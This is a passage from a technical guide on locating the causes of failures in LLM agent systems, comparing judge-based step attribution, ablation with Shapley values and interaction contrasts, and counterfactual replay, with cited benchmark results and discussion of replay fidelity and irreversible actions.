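
EMFA finds the right step in the hand-crafted runs 3.45 percentage points more often than CHIEF, the previous best method, but there are only 58 of those runs, so the lead is two runs. CHIEF's score is also in doubt. Its published step accuracies are 29.3% on the hand-crafted runs and 45.6% on the others. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran it with GPT-4o on half of the runs for *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* and got 14.9% and 25.9%. Differences in set-up may explain part of that gap, but EMFA's scores also come from its own developers and might drop in the same way if others reran it.

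Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also describe what they call downstream contamination, a reason judges tend to pick a step later than the actual error. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its failed attempts to recover look far worse than the click, so a judge that rates each step separately picks one of those attempts as the error.

Their own method, SOAP, scores each step without asking a model for a verdict. It runs a small open model over the log and gives each step a suspicion score *S* based on the model's internal representation of that step. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts, to estimate which steps depend on which. A step's final score is *S* + *γB*, where *B* is the average suspicion score of the later steps that depend on it and *γ* sets how much *B* counts.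 The failed recoveries therefore raise the wrong click's score. SOAP needs other failed runs for comparison and some labelled runs for tuning.

The newest step scores, all from October 2026 and all without the correct answers, are as follows.

| Method and model | Who&When, generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
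| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| All at once, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 5.8% |

The lower three rows come from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who tested on half of each set. ErrorProbe prompts one model to propose a diagnosis and another to verify it. Methods that trace dependencies or check their diagnoses do far better than asking a model a single question, but even the best misses the labelled step at least half the time.

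Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, since experts disagree about many of them and 25 of the Who&When runs end with an answer that the harness invented. Some may also come from the judges, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of these scores comes from a leading model of late 2026. But newer models do not always do better. With three more recent open-weight models, EMFA found the right step in 25% to 29% of the hand-crafted runs and about 40% of the others, both lower than with GPT-4o, possibly because EMFA's prompts suit GPT-4o better.

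Scores are much higher on other benchmarks. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model that found the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%, while the three judging procedures found the right step in only 18% to 22% of the same runs. But the benchmark, TracerTraj, gets its labels from replays and deliberately injected faults, and the model was trained on examples labelled the same way. Injected faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones, so the result does not carry over directly to natural failures.

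Judges may be more useful for analyzing many runs together than for analyzing one. In the 2025 study, all three procedures correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors across the hand-crafted runs, even though they were usually wrong about the step where the decisive error occurred. But that agent was the web surfer, and a judge that always blamed the web surfer would have passed the same test.

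## Ablation: removing or replacing parts of the system

Ablation means removing or replacing a component, or its input, and running the system again to measure how the results change. It lets an engineer test what would have happened if a component had worked better, which a judge that reads a trace can only predict. What the engineer learns depends on what was changed and how.

| Change | In the margin example | Question it answers |
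|---|---|---|
| Delete the component | Run without the checker | Does the system need this component? |
| Swap its model | Put a stronger model in the extractor's role | Would another model do this job better? |
| Improve its prompt | Tell the extractor to read the footnotes | Can the same model do better? |
| Substitute a correct output | Give the analyst the figure 400 | How much would a perfect extractor help? |
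| Substitute a correct input | Give the extractor the current filing | How much of the error comes from what the extractor receives? |

Deleting the revenue extractor would make every run fail, because the analyst would have no revenue figure. This would show that the extraction step is necessary, but not that the extractor does it badly.

### Correcting one component at a time

Researchers were replacing components' outputs with correct ones well before the current generation of agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what the image showed, a small statistical language model turned the words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the best match. Crowd workers corrected one component's output, the system continued from the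 correction, and workers rated the final caption. Earlier researchers had also put people in place of components, but mainly to measure the damage each component did, whereas Nushi and colleagues wanted to know which repair to make first.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions (1,000 images) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
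| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Even a perfect reranker could not have chosen a good caption for 19.2% of the images, because the workers found none among the ten candidates.

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so on average the repairs hardly depended on each other. For individual images they sometimes did. In one, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

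### Average contribution and the cause of one failure

The reranker's 15.8 points describe 1,000 images together and don't show what went wrong with any one of them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines a system's sensitivity to a change at stage *j* as

Δ<sub>*j*</sub> = (average error rate before the change) − (average error rate after it)

A positive value shows that the change reduces errors, but as the paper points out, it does not show that stage *j* is the only root cause.

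Suppose the margin system gets 80 of 100 filings right, and 92 with a reference extractor, a version the engineer trusts. The gain of 12 could consist of 15 repaired runs and 3 newly spoiled ones, with 5 of the original failures left unrepaired. Yesterday's wrong margin might be one of the 15 or one of the 5. To find out, the engineer has to run the reference extractor on that filing several times. Replacing an extractor that fails once in a thousand runs would barely change the average, even though the extractor caused that one failure.

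In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose separate ways to assign credit and blame when training teams of agents. After a success, they divide the credit according to each agent's average contribution, and after a failure they look for the first error. They have not yet tested the method.

### Credit for two components

Let *v* be the system's success rate after replacing the components named in parentheses with reference versions. Then *v*(none) is the original system's success rate, and *v*(AB) is the success rate with both A and B replaced.

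*Leave-one-out* changes a single component and leaves the others alone. A's score is *v*(A) − *v*(none). (The name comes from the version in which the engineer deletes one component from the full team.)

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also takes account of what happens after other replacements. Imagine replacing the components one by one in random order. A's Shapley value is the average change in the success rate when A's turn comes. With two components, A comes first half the time, so

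*φ*<sub>A</sub> = ½[*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(AB) − *v*(B)]

With *n* components, the value for component *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of the other components and |*S*| is its size. The values always add up to the total change from replacing everything. Components that play the same part get equal values, and one that never makes a difference gets zero.

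The *interaction contrast* measures how far the joint gain differs from the sum of the separate gains:

*v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none)

In the Northfield run, the planner wrote a wrong date and the checker missed it, so correcting either would have been enough. Suppose that over many such tasks the success rate is 0.2 for the original system and 0.9 after replacing the planner, the checker or both. The contrast is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. If instead one component gets the year wrong and another independently picks the wrong company, only replacing both helps. The success rate then stays at 0.2 after replacing either one and rises to 0.9 after replacing both, so the contrast is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.7.

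| Situation | *v*(none) | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(AB) | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either repair is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.7 |
| Only both together help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | +0.7 |
| Half the tasks of each kind | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, although a single repair is enough in the first case and useless in the second.

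The contrast of zero in the last row is an average, and it makes the effects of the two repairs look additive even though they aren't in any single task. An engineer who suspects such a mixture of tasks should sort the failures into similar groups and calculate a contrast for each.

For larger systems, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives a standard index that averages the contrast for a pair of components over every combination of the others. The index is positive when the two components complement each other and negative when they are redundant.

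An interaction error can leave the contrast at zero. In the currency example, perfect extractors that report the same correct numbers would still produce a margin of 17.5%. If the new costs extractor happens to report in euros, the margin comes out right and the old extractor appears to be at fault, even though it met its contract.

### Two bad memories

Inherited errors can also require two repairs at once. Suppose two of an agent's stored notes contain the outdated revenue figure of 440. Deleting one note changes nothing, because the agent still reads the other.

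*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that if either of two memories is enough to lower the success rate by Δ, both get a leave-one-out score of zero and a Shapley value of −Δ/2. Its method estimates the Shapley values from random orderings and ranks the harmful memories. It then hides the worst one, the worst two and so on, checking each time whether the answer recovers. It does not change the permanent store, since a memory that misleads the agent on one question may help it with another. In tests with planted memories, the method recovered 82.3% of the tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than leave-one-out.

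### Crossing inputs with components

Correcting a component's input shows whether its error depended on that input. Replacing the component as well gives four versions of the run, which more clearly separate errors the component introduced from those it inherited. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Original input and extractor | Corrected input only | Reference extractor only | Both | Likely explanation |
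|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 95% | Inherited: the filing is wrong |
| 10% | 10% | 95% | 95% | Introduced: the extractor misreads a sound filing |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% | The input has a defect that a better extractor can overcome |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 95% | Two errors, one inherited and one introduced |

The filing with the correcting footnote is an example of the third row. Replacing the filing with a cleaned-up version fixes the run, and so does replacing the extractor with one that reads footnotes. Whether the original extractor introduced the error depends on what its contract required it to do.

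The reference extractor has to receive the same material and do the same job as the original. If it can also search for a newer filing, a purely inherited error will look like the case in the third row.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, ran a related experiment on a customer-service pipeline. One step rewrites the customer's request, a planner interprets it, a router chooses a tool, and a last step writes the reply. The pipeline ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the reference outputs. Yoon and Kim corrected everything before a given step, then either ran that step again or kept its old output. In 491 of 500 tasks, running the router again gave a better result than keeping its old output, which suggests that many of its errors depended on its input.

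The size of the effect is harder to trust. Rerunning the reply writer on corrected input improved the failure score by 0.589, exactly as much as inserting the reference reply. That would suggest GPT-4o-mini wrote a perfect reply whenever its input was correct, which is unlikely.

### The same team under four interventions

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four ways of testing an agent's importance:

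- **Agent ablation:** delete the agent and run the team without it.
- **Introspective removal:** ask a model to predict how the team would have done without the agent.
- **Model replacement:** keep the role but run it on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5.4.
- **Prompt optimization:** keep the role and the model but give the agent an automatically improved prompt.

They applied these to teams of four to six agents on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Some teams had an orchestrator, while in others the agents worked independently or as equals.

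The ranking of agents depended heavily on whether the intervention deleted an agent, swapped its model or improved its prompt. By Shapley value, deleting the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34 in every team that had one. Swapping its model generally changed the rate by no more than 0.04 in either direction, so having an orchestrator mattered much more than which of the two models it used. In the programming teams without an orchestrator, deleting the agent that writes the code lowered the success rate by more than 0.6, while improving its prompt raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03.

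Lu and colleagues also measured how evenly each intervention divided credit among the agents, from 0 (one agent gets it all) to 1 (all get the same amount). For PlanCraft teams led by an orchestrator, the score was 0.58 with deletion and 0.93 with model replacement.

These differences matter when an engineer uses the ranking to choose a repair. Giving a better prompt to the agent chosen by deletion score led to an average success rate of 44.2%. Choosing the agent by how much a better prompt had helped in earlier tests led to 48.0%, and the tests cost less.

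The results of an ablation also depend on how success is measured. In a team of medical agents that Lu and colleagues audited, the ranking of agents almost reversed when the measure changed from diagnostic accuracy to medical ethics. Swapping the model behind the specialist doctor agents slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other swap.

Introspective removal is by far the cheapest of the four. Testing every combination of agents on PlanCraft cost about $27 with a judge and $705 with real deletions. But the judges' predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because the judges predicted success where the real team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and asking a judge to reason step by step or revise its answer did not consistently help. The judges did well on independent programming agents,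 where only one agent could write code and a team without that agent was bound to fail.

That result casts some doubt on methods such as EMFA, in which a model judges whether a correction would have prevented a failure. But the error rates may differ, because predicting the effect of one small correction may be easier than predicting how a team would perform without one of its members.

### When leave-one-out credit falls to zero

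Leave-one-out needs *n* + 1 versions of a system with *n* components, while exact Shapley values need about 2<sup>*n*</sup>. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The largest cost reduction was smaller, about 8 times, because some combinations ran on a cheaper model. Leave-one-out also ranked the agents similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 for the four interventions, where 1 means the same order.

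Lu and colleagues changed agents in the order given by each method and averaged success over the whole range, from no agents changed to all of them. The average was only 0.004 lower with leave-one-out than with Shapley values. Success at either end of the range is the same for any ranking, so the average somewhat understates the difference between the methods.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) is much less favourable to leave-one-out. Suppose three agents give the same perfect answer, and one such answer is enough to earn the full 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so leave-one-out gives each agent zero credit. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3 points.

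The zeros correctly describe the effect of removing one agent, but they would mislead an engineer who concluded that none of the agents matters and removed all three. Testing pairs in the full team doesn't reveal the redundancy, because the score is still 14 after two agents are removed. It appears only in smaller teams. With the third agent absent, the contrast for the other two is 14 − 14 − 14 + 0 = −14.

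Jiang and colleagues also tested real answers to 50 medical questions, each from a team of three agents. The leave-one-out ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.575 with the exact Shapley ranking. Kendall's measure usually gives lower numbers than the one Lu and colleagues used. In one case, the exact credits for two agents were 3 and 11 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0 and 8. When Jiang and colleagues assumed an identical copy of every agent, the correlation fell to zero.

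The paper's method, SLIC, uses a model to infer from a single trace which agents supported each scored part of the answer. It reached 0.814 without rerunning smaller teams. The test suited SLIC because the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. When agents build on each other's work, SLIC would face the same difficulties as other provenance tracing.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lu and colleagues' WorkBench teams included two agents with identical roles, and in those teams the correlation for deletion fell to 0.50 when agents worked independently and to 0.10 when they worked as equals. Part of the good agreement elsewhere came from essential agents, which both methods easily ranked at the top. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place and ranked only the others, the correlation dropped by 0.11 on average. Leave-one-out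 is therefore a reasonable first test for a team with distinct roles, but a poor one when several agents can do the same job or several checkers look for the same mistake.

### When the rest of the system reacts

Removing an orchestrator can stop the whole system, because no other component assigns the work. Researchers often score a stopped system as zero, so the orchestrator gets a great deal of credit for keeping the system running, even if it plans badly. Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose replacing an absent agent with a fixed baseline, such as an older model. This keeps the system running, but the result depends on the baseline. Lu and colleagues found that rankings changed with the substitute, and that one very small model was so weak that replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent.

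Removing a less essential component causes a milder version of the problem. If the engineer deletes one of two researchers, the orchestrator may give the other one more work, which will change every later message. The measured effect then combines the loss of the agent with how the remaining agents adjust.

A component may also have come to rely on another's mistakes. In Yoon and Kim's tests, inserting the reference output helped most at the router. But when they added five examples of the router's worst mistakes, with corrections, to its prompt, the failure score (lower is better) rose by 0.243 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.683 with Qwen3-32b, and barely changed with Llama 4 Scout. Similar examples for the step that rewrites the request lowered the average score with all three models. These improvements were not statistically significant on their own, but the difference between the two repairs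 was significant for two of the models.

Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps had adapted to the router's usual errors, so changing its behaviour disrupted them. Their evidence is indirect, because they measure adaptation by how much a step improves when its input improves, and a step that only inherited errors would improve in the same way. The five examples may simply have made the router choose worse tools. Inserting the reference choice at the router lowered the failure score by about 2 with GPT-4o-mini, so later steps could evidently handle that change. Inserting a perfect output shows how much improving a step could help, but not whether a particular prompt change will achieve that improvement.

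### The cost of trying every combination

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, tools had by far the largest Shapley value on questions that require combining several facts. Planning had a negative value, so adding it lowered scores on average. Over ten repetitions, the model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions.

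Liu's results also show how noisy interaction contrasts can be. Averaged over ten repetitions, self-reflection lowered the score by 0.040 when the model had only tools and raised it by 0.005 when it also had structured reasoning, a contrast of 0.045. In a single repetition, the changes were −0.072 and +0.054, and the contrast was 0.126, which looks like a strong interaction. A statistical model that summed the separate effects of the five additions explained 92% of the variation between combinations.

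The results may not carry over to a different model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores for the combinations Liu tested were nearly identical, so an engineer who upgrades a model can't assume that an earlier ablation still holds.

Estimating a contrast takes more runs than estimating a single success rate, because a contrast combines the uncertainty of four rates. If all four are near 0.5 and each comes from *m* independent runs, the contrast has a standard error of 1/√*m*. Distinguishing a contrast of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors therefore takes 400 runs of each version, or 1,600 in total. Running the same tasks on every version can reduce that number.

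The number of versions grows faster still. Five components can be kept or removed in 32 combinations, ten in 1,024 and twenty in more than a million. Choosing among several models for each role multiplies the combinations. Three models can be assigned to three roles in 27 ways, and Barrak tested eight of them.

Sampling random orderings avoids running every combination, but its guarantees are weak for small systems. Yang, Sun and colleagues prove a bound that requires about 1,200 orderings to estimate ten Shapley values to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is more than the 1,024 combinations that exist, though the bound is cautious and fewer orderings may be enough in practice. An engineer who has already narrowed the search to two parts, perhaps by reading the trace, needs to run only four versions of the system.

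## Counterfactual replay: changing a step and running on

Counterfactual replay investigates a single failure. An engineer restores the run to the moment before a suspect step, changes something, and lets the system run from there. Anthropic's investigators did this when they edited the transcripts of the cybersecurity incidents and watched how the models continued. Ablation instead changes a component in every run and measures an average, so it doesn't show what went wrong in a particular failure.

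### The procedure

1. Restore the state just before step *t*. This includes the messages each model had seen and any files, databases or settings the run had changed.
2. Make one change at step *t*.
3. Let the same system run to the end, and repeat this many times from the restored state.
4. Restore the same state again, repeat the original step without the change, and run forward just as often.
5. Subtract the success rate of the unedited reruns from that of the edited ones.

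The unedited reruns are the control. Without them, an engineer can't distinguish a repair from a second attempt that happened to go well.

Causal Agent Replay, a tool that Shah published in June 2026, offers five kinds of change.

| Change | In the margin example | What a higher success rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step | The extractor reads the same filing again | The misreading was partly chance |
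| Replace the action | The extractor reports 400 | The rest of the chain works once it has the right figure |
| Replace the observation | The extractor receives the current filing | The outdated filing mattered |
| Edit the context | An earlier note saying "440" disappears | The note influenced the extractor |
| Swap the model from this step on | A stronger model takes over | The original model was a limit, or the stronger one can work around the problem |

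### How many reruns it takes

Suppose the unedited reruns succeed 6 times in 20 and the edited ones 13 times in 20. The rates are 30% and 65%, a difference of 35 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20) = 0.148

and 1.96 standard errors are 29 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 6 to 64 points. The change probably helps, but it may help a little or a great deal. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 170 reruns of each kind.

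A single successful rerun therefore proves little, because in this example 30% of reruns would succeed with no change at all. *VERSE* (2026), a system that improves the harness around coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. Here, that would cut the chance of a lucky pass from 30% to 9%.

Reruns often succeed by luck, without any edit. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failed runs in which small agents did back-office work for a simulated retailer. They kept only tasks that an agent failed repeatedly, yet unedited reruns from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Only 3.5% succeeded when started at the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, partly because they had selected failures with a low rerun success rate at that point. Because the chance of recovery depends on where a rerun starts, the unedited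 control has to start at the same step as the edited run.

A successful run can also fail by chance when it is rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. An engineer who had made a harmless edit before one of the failed reruns might have blamed the edit.

One of the retailer runs shows how much the choice of edit matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because an email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to read the run and replace one action.

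| Replacement | Edited reruns that succeeded | Unedited reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A new email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Looking up an order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A different refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With so few reruns, 5 against 1 is barely significant (*p* = 0.048 on Fisher's exact test) and 3 against 0 is not (*p* = 0.17). Two different edits seem to help, which fits Canale and Soulis's warning that an effective correction need not target the earliest cause. Over all 62 failures, the models' edits raised the success rate by 32 to 51 points on average, but five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

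Testing every step this way takes a lot of compute. The retailer failures averaged 66 steps, so 20 edited and 20 unedited reruns at each step would take 2,640 reruns for an average failure. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used replay to train a coding model and tried one alternative at no more than four steps of each run. Training still took 321 GPU-hours instead of 188. It makes sense to read the trace first and replay only the few steps that look suspicious.

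### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

The simplest change is to rerun the model at step *t* without correcting anything. This also reruns every later step, so even a step without an error can seem to affect the outcome.

Suppose the costs extractor runs first and always reads correctly. The revenue extractor runs next and misreads 400 as 440 in one run out of five. Restarting a failed run at either extractor fixes it 80% of the time, even though the costs extractor made no mistake, because the revenue extractor runs again in both cases. Restarting at the analyst never fixes it, because the analyst's input already contains the 440.

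Shah's last-chance rule picks the revenue extractor here because it is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Its choice can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the checker could open the filing and would catch the wrong figure 5% of the time. In 20 reruns, it would most likely rescue the run once or not at all, too rarely for the interval to exclude zero, so the rule would pick the extractor. In 200 reruns, it would rescue about ten, enough for the rule to pick the checker.

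Redrawing single steps also gives confusing results when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tested this on an artificial model with known causes, in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Judging by the results, each goes wrong 30% of the time. Starting from a failed run, redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a total effect of 91 points. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 70 points. Restarting at the earlier step redraws both, so its effect is also 91 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, far more than the total effect.

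Shapley values divide the total correctly. The exact value is 0.455 for each of the two steps, and Causal Agent Replay estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for a third step that played no part. In another artificial model, with one decisive step in the middle, the last-chance rule found that step. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and the replay is perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the tool only on these two artificial models.

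### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

Other methods start with a guess about what went wrong and test it by replay. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a long run into trials, each made up of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each trial, a model predicts which step failed and rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent. The system restarts from that point three times.

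A guess counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but the run made little or no progress. If they did not carry it out, the result is usually inconclusive. The table covers three sets of research and web tasks that Magentic-One had failed, and a set of mathematics problems that a different team of agents had failed, all with GPT-4o.

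| Tasks | Edited reruns that succeeded | Guesses validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other easy GAIA tasks | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus mathematics problems | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

In one refuted case, the model guessed that the web surfer had failed to open a data file, but the file was already open, and telling the web surfer to open it did not help. An inconclusive replay can still reveal a missing ability. In one such case, the edit told the web surfer to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDFs, after which edits to the orchestrator's messages solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

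The success rates do not subtract the rate at which unedited reruns succeed. If unedited reruns succeed with probability *p*, an edit that has no effect passes the two-out-of-three test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 21.6% for *p* = 0.3 and 2.8% for *p* = 0.1. Chance is probably a smaller problem for the hard web tasks than for the mathematics problems. The mathematics team had solved 91% of its problems on the first attempt, so a plain retry might have fixed some of its failures.

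*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) edits individual steps of a single agent's run. A model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible for the failure if any of them makes the run succeed. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks. With three tries per step and many steps per run, some edits will succeed by chance, and the method does not subtract the success rate of unedited reruns.

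Many of these repairs were also never rerun. For 181 of them, on two web-research benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each benchmark, these predictions were 91% and 86% accurate. The 201 program repairs are better evidence because the corrected code was run against tests.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. The method proposes a faulty step, writes a correction specific to that diagnosis and replays the run. If the outcome changes, the method treats this as evidence when it makes its final choice. Lin and colleagues report the most accurate localization on all four of their benchmarks among methods using the same model as auditor. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the correction is a message inserted into the recorded conversation, and the controls include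 placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. These controls matter because any interruption might prompt an agent to reconsider.

### Failing from the start and failing from the middle

Before looking for a faulty step, an engineer should check whether the system can do the task at all. *Before the Fall* introduces a method for this called Delta-Minimal Failing Prefixes. A prefix is the opening part of a run. The method compares the failure rate of reruns that keep the first *k* steps with the failure rate of reruns from the beginning:

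Δ(*k*) = P(failure after keeping the first *k* steps) − P(failure from the start)

The aim is to find the shortest prefix for which Δ is clearly positive. In this example, with 20 reruns on each side, the engineer keeps the first four steps.

| Failures from the start | Failures after keeping four steps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The system can't do the task as given |
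| 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Something went wrong in the first four steps |
| 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | The system is unstable, and the reruns don't point to a step |

In the second case, the engineer would try shorter prefixes. If keeping two steps leads to 4 failures in 20 and keeping three leads to 17, the third step is probably where the run went wrong.

The researchers tested small open models on 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, files and inventory. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a turning point partway through, 5 were failures from the start and 7 were too unstable to classify. They also planted mild faults in evidence, memory or tool arguments. Of 50 such runs, only 7 had a clear turning point, while 20 would have failed from the start and 23 were unstable. Even in a run with a known fault, replay often can't show that the fault decided the outcome.

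The paper calls failures from the start "capability failures", but a system can also fail every time because the brief is wrong or the message format leaves out the currency. To tell these causes apart, the engineer has to rerun the task from the start with a corrected brief, a different model or a better format.

### Identical requests and different answers

All of these comparisons assume that a replay resembles the original run. With hosted models, even identical requests can produce different answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same requests twice with the same random seed. They could compare four pairs of calls, and none matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 of its calls. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, does not guarantee identical answers either. Shah explains that rounding varies slightly with the other requests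 the server processes at the same time.

Repeated reruns with a control can account for this variation if it affects the changed and control runs equally. But they estimate how often runs like this one would succeed after the change, whereas a strict counterfactual is what would have happened in this run with the same randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) came closer to a strict counterfactual by reusing the random draws behind each word the model had written and inferring the likely randomness in the environment. In a simulated phone network, the method's estimates of data speed had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh rerun. The method needs control over how the model samples its words, which providers of hosted models rarely offer.

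Restoring a model's text does not exactly restore its state. As a model writes, it keeps the results of its calculations on the text so far. Most replay tools discard those results and give the model the text as a new prompt, so the model recalculates them with slightly different rounding. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on small open models solving arithmetic problems. Where a model had nearly chosen a different word, Matteson tried that word and compared how often the continuations succeeded.

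In 9% to 23% of the estimates, two identical passes from the stored state disagreed on whether the original word had helped, hurt or made no difference. Feeding the text back in raised disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Both kinds of disagreement disappeared when Matteson used software that makes the calculations independent of other requests. Most disagreements were between a small effect and none, and they roughly cancelled out on average. The noise therefore matters most when someone uses a handful of reruns to pick out one decisive word or step. Matteson tested choices of single words, so the size of the effect may differ for whole agent steps.

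### Hidden state

Li and colleagues call an environment restorable if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original one. Checking that the visible files match does not establish this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested the gap between the two with a program that followed fixed rules, so no language model could add variation. Tool calls in their environment failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and confirmed that the saved data matched exactly. The restored run still departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail.

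Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run exposed the problem. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the random sequence, every difference disappeared. The final grade never changed, because the program kept retrying failed calls, but an agent that gave up after one failure might have ended differently. They recommend that every replay study report how often restored runs match unedited ones, which they found had not been done for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

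In November 2026, Liu and Lu audited all 71 failed runs in an old collection from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps (*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, 2026). They reran each run's recorded code without a model and accepted the run if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched twice.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers also reset before each step |
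|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the top row came from printed login tokens with different expiry times. The different times don't affect recorded code, but a live agent reads the printed text and might react to it.

Passing every check also did not guarantee that a replay would continue from a state equivalent to the original's, even if it matched the original up to the edit. In one run that both methods admitted, Liu and Lu added the same password reset request to each reconstruction. The responses matched, but the resulting databases differed because the hidden random states were different. They then added a short program that logged out of the current session and tried to use an earlier one. In one reconstruction the two sessions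 shared a login token, so the later request failed. In the other they had different tokens, and the program added to a playlist.

### Actions that no one can undo

Restoring a transcript does not undo actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using simulated tools, and Causal Agent Replay does not cover real tools with side effects. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) allows replay of such a tool only if the engineer can reset it, repeating the action has no further effect, or another action, such as cancelling an order, can compensate for it.

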